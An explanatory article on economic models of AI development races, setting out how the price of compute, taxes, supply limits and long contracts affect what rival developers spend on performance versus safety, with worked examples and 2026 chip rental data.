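# How the price of compute affects races to develop a dangerous technology

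## What a technology race is, and what developers pay for compute

In a technology race, several developers, which may be companies or states, try to build the same technology, and most of the benefit goes to whoever finishes first. The United States ran the Manhattan Project in the 1940s partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and many researchers now describe the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race too. Such a race is dangerous when precautions take time or money and a developer that skips them may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including its rivals.

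AI developers compete largely with computing power, or compute, which consists of chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people working on all three. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects made by a handful of firms, so a seller can charge for each one and a government can tax or withhold them.

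### One stock of chips, several uses

A developer can use its chips to answer customers' requests, to improve the performance of its next system, or to make its systems safer, for instance by testing them for dangerous behaviour or using another model to monitor them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers.

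The research half covers several kinds of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training run, which produces the released model, took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. The breakdown doesn't list safety separately, and doing so would be hard because an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions may improve both its safety and its performance. Still, chip time used for a safety test can't be used for anything else, and a developer can move chip time between safety and other work without buying more chips.

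### The forms the price takes

The price of compute, r, is what a developer pays for one unit, such as one chip for one hour. A developer that buys its chips pays at the start and has to spread the cost over the hours they work. A $30,000 chip that works for 30,000 hours costs a dollar an hour, before electricity, buildings and interest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and mostly rent. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

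Electricity is a small part of the price of compute. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, running on 1.9 gigawatts of power, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 11 cents an hour, about 4% of the rent, so doubling electricity prices would barely change r. The cost of a training run depends far more on how well a developer uses its chips. Denain and Wu assume that chips in large training runs do 15% to 35% of the calculations they could in theory. By their formula, a run of 10²⁵ calculations on chips that rent for $2.74 an hour costs about $51 million at the bottom of that range and $22 million at the top.

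Sometimes a developer cannot get all the compute it wants at the going rate. Suppose a developer wants to rent 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, but its suppliers have only 60,000 available, and one more chip would be worth $5 an hour to it. The developer pays $3 but plans as if it paid $5, because any experiment, safety test or customer has to be worth at least $5 an hour for each chip it uses. Economists call this $5 the shadow price.

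Anthropic experienced some of this scarcity in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took on $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. According to the research firm Sacra, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 2.08 to 1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on the higher cost of the short-term capacity. With revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion more than it would have at the old ratio. This is a rough measure of what the shortage cost, since other factors may also have changed the ratio.

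Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic but also compete with it by building their own AI. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Google's own AI laboratory may not pay market rent for compute. In that case, each hour it uses costs Google what it could have earned by renting that hour to someone else.

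Long contracts delay the effect of price changes on what developers pay. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that it owes this money even if its customers leave. If rents fall next year, the developer will still owe the same amount for the capacity it has under contract. It would pay less only for additional chips, and it would earn less from subletting the ones it has.

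### Why the price changes

The effect of a fall in r on a race can depend on what caused it. The simplest cause is a fall in suppliers' costs. If chip designers find a cheaper way to do the same calculations, every developer pays less, and nobody's reasons for wanting to win change. A theorist who lowers r in a model and holds everything else fixed is studying this case.

The racers' own demand can also raise the price of compute. If the prize starts to look bigger, they all try to buy more at once. Because the supply chain for AI chips is "highly inelastic", as Sastry and colleagues put it, much of the extra money goes into higher prices instead of more chips. The bigger prize can also lead developers to cut more corners, so a rise in both rents and corner-cutting doesn't show that expensive compute makes developers reckless. Other buyers affect the price too, since Epoch AI estimates that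 the leading AI laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. A surge in those buyers' demand affects the racers much as a rise in suppliers' costs would.

Governments also affect the price of compute. They already subsidise access to it, invest in domestic chip production and restrict exports to competing countries. Unlike a general fall in chip prices, a policy can target one developer or attach conditions to a low price. An export control may leave the official price unchanged and raise the shadow price only for developers who can no longer buy the chips.

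### The parts of a race model

Economists and political scientists study races with small mathematical models. Nearly all of these models include a prize for winning, a possible disaster that wipes out the prize and harms winners and losers alike, a contest success function, and a prediction about behaviour. The contest success function is a rule that turns the rivals' performance into each one's chance of getting the prize. In some models the best performer always wins, while in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) each developer's chance equals its share of everyone's combined performance. The prediction is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone.

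A made-up example with two developers, A and B, puts these together. Each can be careful or hasty. The prize is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time; if only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time. A careful developer never causes a disaster, and a hasty one does so with a probability of 20%, independently of its rival. A disaster destroys the prize, costs each developer 25 and costs the rest of the world 200. These are the expected payoffs, A's first:

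| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 11, 59 |
| **A is hasty** | 59, 11 | 23, 23 |

If only A is hasty, it avoids disaster 80% of the time and then wins 80% of the time, which is worth 64. The 20% chance of losing 25 lowers this to 59, which is still more than the 50 A gets if both are careful. If B is hasty, A also does better by being hasty, getting 23 instead of 11. The same reasoning applies to B, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right corner, where both are hasty. There, the chance of a disaster is 36%, and both developers are worse off than if both had been careful.

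Developers turn hasty because they bear only part of the harm they risk. When A turns hasty against a careful B, its better odds of winning are worth 30 to it. The added risk of disaster raises expected harm by 70, but only 21 of that falls on A, with 9 falling on B and 40 on the rest of the world. A developer that bore the full 70 would stay careful.

In some races, the best response to a careful rival is to be careful too. If each developer's own loss from a disaster is 80 instead of 25, haste against a careful rival yields only 48, less than the 50 from staying careful. Haste is still the best response to haste (3.2 against 0). The race then has two equilibria, one safe and one dangerous, and each developer will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's position in roughly this way. On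 his reading, Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A developer that had no intention of slowing down could take the same position.

### The founding model: Racing to the Precipice

Most later work on dangerous AI races builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, n developers compete, each with its own capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains capability as how fast a developer could build the technology, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each developer then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score is certain to win.

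Only the winner can cause a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. A developer regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster at e = 0.4, and as equally bad at e = 1.

A developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Safety never lowers a developer's score by more than one point, so when µ is large, capability decides the race and skimping on safety helps little. When µ is small, a developer can win by taking risks.

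The equilibrium is easiest to find when no developer knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them choose the same safety level and one shaves off a sliver. Its chance of winning rises by the sliver divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. Against that, it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by the size of the sliver. Gain and loss balance when

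safety = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two developers choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster climbs from 50% to 80%.

When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try to overtake. It would have a reason if the leader chose a higher safety level.

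Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each developer knows only its own capability. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

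Risk rises with enmity in every column. It generally rises with the number of developers too, but it can fall when developers know only their own capability. In that case, only weak developers gamble, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more developers. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two developers and 4.0% with five.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when developers don't know where they stand, because a developer that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. The order of the last two columns is less consistent, and it reverses when µ and enmity are both low.

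This result depends heavily on the rule that a developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that rule and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to raise the chance of winning. They also found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Given that evidence, the advice to keep developers uninformed about capabilities looks doubtful. The effect of enmity is easier to believe because it follows from how much a developer minds losing.

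### Capability that nobody buys

Developers in *Racing to the Precipice* don't buy anything. Their capability is assigned at random, and more safety lowers their score. The model therefore has no price of compute, r, to vary, and the obvious ways of adding one give opposite answers about how it affects the race.

Suppose the price of compute halves and every developer's capability doubles as a result. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and no information, µ rises from 1 to 2 and the probability of disaster drops from 50% to zero. But cheaper compute might also double what a developer gains by skimping on safety, if the chips it takes from safety tests now add twice as much performance. Every score then doubles, the ranking stays the same, and the probability of disaster is still 50%. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how compute turns into performance and how it turns into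 safety, which the model doesn't specify.

Jensen and colleagues criticized the whole line of earlier work for treating capabilities as "exogenously endowed by nature", when real developers have to pay for theirs. In their own model, each developer buys compute at a price r and decides how much of it to use for safety.

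## How a change in price alters what rivals spend and buy

When compute gets cheaper, developers can save the money or buy more compute. In the simplest kind of race, they buy just enough more that their total spending stays the same. This is easiest to see in a race with no disasters, where developers use all their compute for performance instead of dividing it between performance and safety.

### A race for a fixed prize

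Suppose n identical developers compete for a prize worth V. Each buys X units of compute at a price of r per unit, so it spends rX, and its performance is B·X^β, where B is a constant and β is the percentage by which performance rises when a developer uses 1% more compute. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, the rule that Jensen and colleagues use. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

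If a developer buys 1% more compute, its performance rises by β%. When all n developers are level, each 1% of extra performance adds (n − 1)/n² percentage points to its chance of winning. The cost is 1% of what it already spends. In equilibrium, gain and cost balance, which gives

spending per developer = βV(n − 1)/n².

The price of compute doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how many chips each developer buys, but not how much each spends.

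If two developers compete for a prize of $100 billion and β = 0.5, each spends $12.5 billion. Buying 1% more compute would cost a developer $125 million and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.125%, a gain also worth $125 million. At $4 per chip-hour (one chip for one hour), each developer buys 3.125 billion chip-hours. At $2, each buys 6.25 billion, and both systems perform 41% better. At either price, each developer has a 50% chance of winning and expects a net gain of $37.5 billion.

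Neither developer profits from cheaper compute, because its rival gets the same discount. Both would profit from a deal to buy less. If each halved its purchases, the odds would still be even and each would save $6.25 billion, but either could then gain by secretly buying more.

Spending does depend on the size of the prize and the number of developers. Doubling the prize doubles spending. With five developers instead of two, each spends only $8 billion, but their combined spending rises from $25 billion to $40 billion. Cheaper compute could therefore raise total spending if it draws new rivals into the race.

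### When the number of chips is fixed

In the example so far, developers could buy as many chip-hours as they wanted at the going price. In a shortage, the supply is fixed and the price adjusts. The two developers spend $25 billion in total at any price, so if suppliers have 6.25 billion chip-hours to sell, the price settles at $4 per chip-hour.

Suppose a government adds a 25% tax to the price sellers charge. If sellers kept charging $4, buyers would pay $5 and want only 5 billion chip-hours, leaving a fifth of the chips idle. Sellers therefore cut their price to $3.20. Buyers still pay $4 with the tax, the government collects $5 billion, and the two developers have the same compute, performance and odds as before. A subsidy wouldn't change the race either, because sellers would raise their price by the full amount of the subsidy.

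This lasts only until supply responds, so a tax that doesn't reduce purchases in its first year can reduce them substantially by its fifth. Sellers who keep less per hour have less reason to build data centres and order chips. If supply eventually falls 1% for every 1% drop in what sellers keep, the buyers' price rises to $4.47 and purchases fall by 11%. If nobody will supply chips for less than $4 in the long run, the price rises to $5 and purchases fall by 20%.

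### A prize that grows with performance

The assumption of a fixed prize is hard to defend for AI. A more capable system can do more paid work, so better performance may raise the value of winning as well as the chance of it. If the prize grows by g% for each 1% of extra performance by the winner, spending is proportional to r raised to the power −gβ/(1 − gβ). When g is zero, the prize is fixed and spending does not depend on r.

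With g = 0.4, β = 0.5 and a prize worth $100 billion when compute costs $4, each developer spends $22.5 billion. If the price halves, each raises its spending by 19%, to $26.8 billion, and buys 2.4 times as much compute. Spending can instead fall with the price if extra performance stops mattering beyond some point. A developer that needs a fixed amount of compute to reach a target buys that amount and keeps the savings.

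### Other buyers of the same chips

Suppose that serving customers and renting to other companies take up another 6.25 billion chip-hours at $4, out of a fixed supply of 12.5 billion, and that spending on these uses is also constant at $25 billion. A 25% tax on all chips still doesn't change what buyers pay or how much they buy. But the same tax on only the chips used for the race does, because sellers can rent to other buyers instead. The racers pay $4.50 including the tax and buy 11% less, while other buyers pay $3.60 and buy 11% more. To collect this tax, a government would have to distinguish race use from other uses, which is hard when a developer can switch the same chips between research and serving customers.

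The presence of other buyers also lets the racers get more compute when the prize grows. Doubling the prize raises the price to $6, and the racers buy a third more compute, all of it from the other buyers' share. If only the racers bought chips, the price would double to $8 and they would get no extra compute.

Demand from outside the race seems substantial. Ornn Data, which publishes an index of rental prices, argued in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download, help keep older chips in use. It estimated that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

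Customers' spending can be a poor guide to how many chips they use. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large models, measured in tokens (the chunks of text they process), rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39% and spending grew only 8%. Unless each chip produced far more tokens than a month earlier, customers used many more chips for little more money.

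### Long contracts

The r in the formula is the price of one more chip-hour, which can be very different from the average price a developer pays. Suppose a developer has a contract for 6.25 billion chip-hours at $2 each, and the market price then rises to $4. If it can't sublet the hours, it uses them all, because leaving a chip idle saves nothing, and the price rise doesn't change how much compute it puts into the race. If it can sublet them, it gives up $4 in rent for every hour it uses. It would then use 3.125 billion hours and sublet the rest for $12.5 billion, enough to cover the whole contract.

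*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, mentions renters who divided up their clusters and sublet them. But it also found laboratories renewing contracts on old chips, which kept those chips off the market. It says AI laboratories dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, with single deals for 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity. Fifty megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

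Buyers on long contracts pay much less than short-term renters. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the price of a megawatt at about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year on five-year contracts. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of chips to megawatts, that is roughly $9.50 per chip-hour on the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 on the five-year ones. Contract length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the deals also differ in date, chips and what the supplier provides.

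Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, argued that the leading private AI companies had used contracts to leave the hourly rental market years earlier. That is true of most of their capacity, but Anthropic still needed short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer in that position pays a low average price for compute but a high price for each additional chip.

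### Suppliers with market power

A single seller supplying the two developers in the original example would gain by raising its price. The developers spend $25 billion at any price, so the seller would earn as much from a billion chip-hours at $25 as from 6.25 billion at $4, and it would have fewer chips to make. It would keep raising the price until customers outside the race left, another supplier entered or the developers found a substitute.

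When the prize grows with performance, the seller has a reason to stop raising its price. With g = 0.4, a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 1.25%, and the seller earns the most by charging five times its cost, or $4 for a chip-hour that costs it 80 cents. A 25% tax then raises the buyers' price by the full 25%, to $5, and cuts their purchases by 24%. The same tax didn't affect buyers at all when supply was fixed, so the effect of a tax depends on whether the seller is holding chips back to keep the price up or already selling every chip it can get made.

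Nvidia clearly has some of this power. Pan's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* cites a person who sells Nvidia's servers to cloud companies and thinks Nvidia can charge almost any price. Nvidia replied that prices depend on the cost of components. Its gross margin has risen by 15 to 20 percentage points over the past several years, though scarcity could raise margins even for a company that withheld no supply. In 2026 production seems to have limited supply, since SemiAnalysis described shortages of advanced chip wafers and memory. The fixed-supply case is therefore the better guide to the short run. In the long run, developers can also try to depend less on their suppliers. Forlini reported, for example, that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres.

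### Rents and spending in 2026

Chip rental prices rose steeply in 2026, most of all for newer chips. The figures here cover four Nvidia chips, which from oldest to newest are the H100, H200, B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That was still below the $2.70 to $3.40 given for the first half of 2023 in the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

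The rental price of a B200 on Ornn's index more than doubled in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026) reported that it had reached $6.75 by 7 September. In early November, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collected advertised prices from dozens of providers, and these were higher still.

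| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reported by | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Ornn index | Tunguz | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | Ornn index | Tunguz | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 7 September | Ornn index | Jeong | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Early November | Median advertised price | Sarı | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because advertised prices tend to be higher than what renters pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, according to EconoTimes, against $2.74 in completed rentals. Prices also swing a lot from week to week. The H100's price rose 22% in the month to 7 September, during a period when it moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3.

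List prices can also be too low to balance supply and demand. Providers of on-demand chips usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, and SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026 they had nothing left to rent. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates for some Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. An investor on X, quoted in Zhao's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, wrote that Nebius had earlier auctioned some scarce capacity for 15% to 20% more than its highest list price. If so, the shadow price was well above the list price.

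AI shares fell sharply in early November, but GPU rental prices didn't clearly follow. In the last week of the month, the price of the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

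Renters seem to expect part of the rise in B200 rents to be temporary. Short-term rents were 28% higher in November than in May, but rents on one-year contracts had risen 22% and those on two-year contracts 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If a two-year price is roughly the average of what renters expect to pay in each year, the expected price for the second year rose only about 6%.

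Developers' spending rose along with rents. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, judging by its revenue for the quarter and its ratio of revenue to that spending. According to SemiAnalysis, its annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Even if Anthropic was then spending twice its revenue on compute, its spending more than doubled in nine months. It plans to spend up to $567 billion in the coming years.

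### What a tax or a supply cut would do

A race for a fixed prize can't explain these figures, because spending in such a race never changes. The most likely explanation is that the prize grew, as both current payments from customers and expected future profits rose. A price rise caused by a larger prize has very different effects from one caused by a tax or a supply cut. The table uses the earlier example of two developers and no other buyers. In every row except the first and the fourth, the price they pay doubles to $8.

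| Change | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Chip-hours per developer | Spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $4 | 3.125 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Prize doubles, supply fixed | $8 | $8 | 3.125 billion | $25 billion |
| Supply halves | $8 | $8 | 1.56 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 100% tax, supply fixed | $4 | $2 | 3.125 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 100% tax, sellers won't accept less than $4 | $8 | $4 | 1.56 billion | $12.5 billion |

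A tax on compute can slow developers down, as the last row shows. Developers in the second row still buy the same amount of compute at $8 because winning is worth twice as much, and a tax doesn't make winning worth more. But a tax doesn't always raise the price of compute, and in the fourth row it has no such effect.

A researcher would need a price rise unrelated to the value of winning to learn how developers respond to price alone. The memory shortage of 2026 may have caused such a rise. SemiAnalysis reported that higher memory prices raised server prices and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters, which reduced the supply of chips for rent.

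However, the direct effect on costs was small. One cloud executive in Pan's report put the cost of a rack of GB300 chips 10% to 15% above its normal level. For a $70,000 chip used for 30,000 hours, that adds 23 to 35 cents an hour, while the hourly rent of a B200 rose by $4.44 between early March and 7 September. SemiAnalysis also traces much of the rise in memory prices to the same surge in demand for AI, so the memory shortage wasn't independent of the race.

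## How the price of compute changes the split between safety and performance

In the contest described so far, developers put all their compute into performance, and there was no risk of disaster. Jensen and colleagues let developers also use compute to make their systems safer, and studied how its price affects the chance of a disaster. They found that cheaper compute can make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on how fast safety and performance grow with compute and how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

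### The model

Each developer splits the compute it buys between performance (Xp units) and safety (Xs units). Two equations turn compute into results:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

The first equation is the one from the simpler contest. In the second, s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of no disaster. The constants A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The exponent α is the safety counterpart of β, so 1% more safety compute raises s by α%. The exponent θ is the safety-performance tradeoff. If performance rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same, s falls by θ%. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be zero or negative, and they think it may be low where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

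A developer's chance of winning is still its share of total performance. The model has two versions, which differ in who can cause a disaster. In the first, every developer can, independently of the others, so total safety σ is the product of their separate chances of not causing one. If two developers each have s = 4, total safety is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In the second version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so total safety for the same two developers is 80%.

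With independent risks, a developer's expected payoff is

σ × (its chance of winning) − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp).

The value of the prize is set to 1, and d is each developer's loss from a disaster, so both d and r are measured relative to the prize. At d = 1, this loss equals the value of the prize. If the prize and the loss both doubled while the price of chips stayed the same, the effect would be the same as halving r.

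Jensen and colleagues found no formula for the equilibrium, so they wrote a program to compute it. The program starts with a guess at what each developer buys and computes each developer's best response to the others' purchases. It repeats this with the new choices until they stop changing, at which point they form a Nash equilibrium. The process isn't guaranteed to converge, but they report that it works well in practice.

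### When dearer compute makes a race safer

The paper's first claim is that when developers are identical and all pay the same price for compute, total safety rises with that price if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. Performance rises by 41%. The extra safety compute alone would also raise s by 41%, but higher performance makes the system harder to make safe. At θ = 0.5, that lowers s by 16%, leaving it 19% higher than before. At θ = 1.5, it lowers s by 41%, leaving it 16% lower than before. In general, increasing both amounts of compute by the same proportion raises s if θ is less than α/β and lowers it if θ is greater. When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more for both uses, so safety tends to rise in the first case and fall in the second.

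This doesn't prove the claim, because developers don't have to expand both uses equally. Jensen and colleagues accepted the claim without proof because it held for every parameter value they tried, a finite set concentrated on the values they found most plausible. Jensen had described the same rule in an online tutorial, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, without working out the mathematics.

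### Why the claim holds

For two identical developers with independent risks, the mathematics turns out to be short. In equilibrium, 1% more of either kind of compute must be worth exactly what it costs, which gives two conditions:

r·Xs = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s)

r·Xp = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

The left-hand sides are what a developer spends on safety and on performance. In a disaster, a developer loses d and its 50% chance of the prize, for a total loss of ½ + d. In the second condition, the ¼ comes from the better odds of winning that more performance brings, and the other term in the brackets is the extra risk of disaster.

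If the prize is $100 billion, α, β and θ are all 0.5, d = 1 and s = 4, the two conditions imply that each developer spends $9.6 billion on safety and $3.2 billion on performance. Buying 1% more safety compute costs $96 million and raises s from 4 to 4.02, which raises total safety from 64% to 64.064%. Avoiding a disaster is worth $150 billion to the developer, so the gain is also $96 million. Buying 1% more performance compute costs $32 million and raises the developer's chance of winning by 0.125 percentage points, which is worth $80 million after allowing for the chance of a disaster. But it also lowers s to 3.99, which costs the developer $48 million, so the net gain is $32 million, equal to the price of the extra compute.

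The price r doesn't appear on the right-hand side of either condition. For any given s, then, a developer's spending on each use is fixed, and the amount of compute it gets for the money is inversely proportional to the price. Putting this into the equation for s gives

s = A·B^(−θ) · r^(θβ−α) · (r·Xs)^α · (r·Xp)^(−θβ).

The last two factors contain only spending, which depends on s, so the price itself affects s only through r^(θβ−α). A higher price raises s if θ is greater than α/β, which makes the exponent positive, and lowers s if θ is less than α/β. If they are equal, the price has no effect on safety, and developers don't change how much they spend on either use.

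Spending also changes with s, but this can't reverse the effect of the price as long as θ isn't negative and α is at most ½. Under those conditions, spending on performance only rises with s, which dampens the effect without reversing it. Spending on safety can rise too, but by at most 2% for each 1% rise in s, which is too little to reverse the effect when α is at most ½. When s is at least ½ (a one-in-three chance of causing no disaster), spending on safety rises by at most 1% for each 1% rise in s, and the argument works for any α up to 1. With n developers, the corresponding upper limit on α is 1/n, or 1 when s is at least (n − 1)/2.

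The argument also assumes that developers buy some compute for both uses and that their plans are the best available to them, not just better than similar plans. It doesn't cover a negative θ, where better performance makes a system safer. The numerical tests are the only evidence in those cases.

The second version of the model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster, has slightly different conditions:

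r·Xs = ασ(1 + d)/[2(1 + s)]

r·Xp = βσ[¼ − θ(1 + d)/(2(1 + s))]

The right-hand sides again don't contain r, so the price has its effect through the same factor and the threshold is still α/β. Here the argument holds for any α up to 1.

The threshold could matter less under a third assumption about risk, that the chance of disaster depends only on the most reckless developer. Polborn (2025) makes this assumption in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, so a developer can't reduce the risk by being more careful than its rival. In Polborn's model, developing with no restraint is always an equilibrium, and more careful equilibria can also exist. Restraint costs no money there, so the model has no price of compute. If safety did require compute, a developer would still gain nothing by being safer than its rival, while becoming less safe would raise everyone's risk. Several levels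 of safety could therefore be equilibria at the same price, and a small change in price might not change the level of safety.

### Two worked cases

The table shows what happens when the price of compute halves, first with θ below the threshold and then with θ above it. In both cases α and β are 0.5, so the threshold is 1. The prize is $100 billion, a disaster costs each developer another $100 billion (d = 1), and risks are independent. The constant A·B^(−θ) is 5.46 in the first case and 3.13 in the second.

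| θ | Price r | Spending on safety | Spending on performance | Safety's share | s | Total safety σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $9.6 billion | $3.2 billion | 75% | 4.00 | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $9.2 billion | $3.8 billion | 71% | 4.46 | 66.7% |
| 1.5 | 1 | $5.3 billion | $2.6 billion | 67% | 11.0 | 84.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | $5.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 71% | 10.5 | 83.4% |

The second race is safer than the first at either price, but only because of the constants chosen for it. A larger θ doesn't make races safe in general.

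As in the simpler contest, developers' total spending barely changes when the price halves. It rises by 1% in the first case and falls by 2% in the second, so each developer buys roughly twice as much compute. In the first case, safety compute rises by 91% and performance compute by 135%. In the second, safety compute rises by 107% and performance compute by 73%, but s still falls because each gain in performance makes safety so much harder to achieve.

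Total safety changes little, rising by 2.7 percentage points in the first case and falling by 0.6 in the second. Even if the price fell by 90%, total safety would go only from 64.0% to 72.7% in the first case and from 84.0% to 82.0% in the second. The gain is larger if performance has no effect on safety (θ = 0), in which case halving the price raises total safety from 64% to 70.8%. Jensen's online summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, likewise concludes that simply changing prices isn't an "especially promising" way to improve safety.

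The effects are small partly because developers shift spending in a way that offsets them. If they had doubled both kinds of compute, s would have risen from 4 to 4.76 in the first case and fallen from 11 to 9.25 in the second. But a developer that has become safer gains less from further safety, so it moves money into performance, and one that has become less safe does the opposite.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds the same result in a different kind of model, where three laboratories race through a period in which AI speeds up AI research. In the baseline scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the laboratories learned 25% more from safety research each month and kept to the same speed, the probability would fall to 63%. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. These probabilities come from a scenario and are not estimates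 of real risks.

Better algorithms can easily outweigh a change in price of this size. In the first case, halving the price has the same effect on s as a 19% rise in A, the productivity of safety research. A 41% rise in B, the productivity of performance research, would cancel that effect. Total safety could therefore fall over a few years in which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve, even if θ is below the threshold and cheaper compute alone would raise it.

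### Safety's share of spending

In both worked cases, when the price of compute halves, the share of spending that goes to safety moves in the opposite direction to total safety. In the first case the share falls from 75% to 71% while total safety rises, and in the second it rises from 67% to 71% while total safety falls. Developers in both races end up spending 71% on safety, but total safety is 66.7% in one and 83.4% in the other.

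This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Dividing the first of the two conditions for independent risks by the second gives

Xs/Xp = (α/β) × (½ + d) / [(1 + s)/4 − θ(½ + d)].

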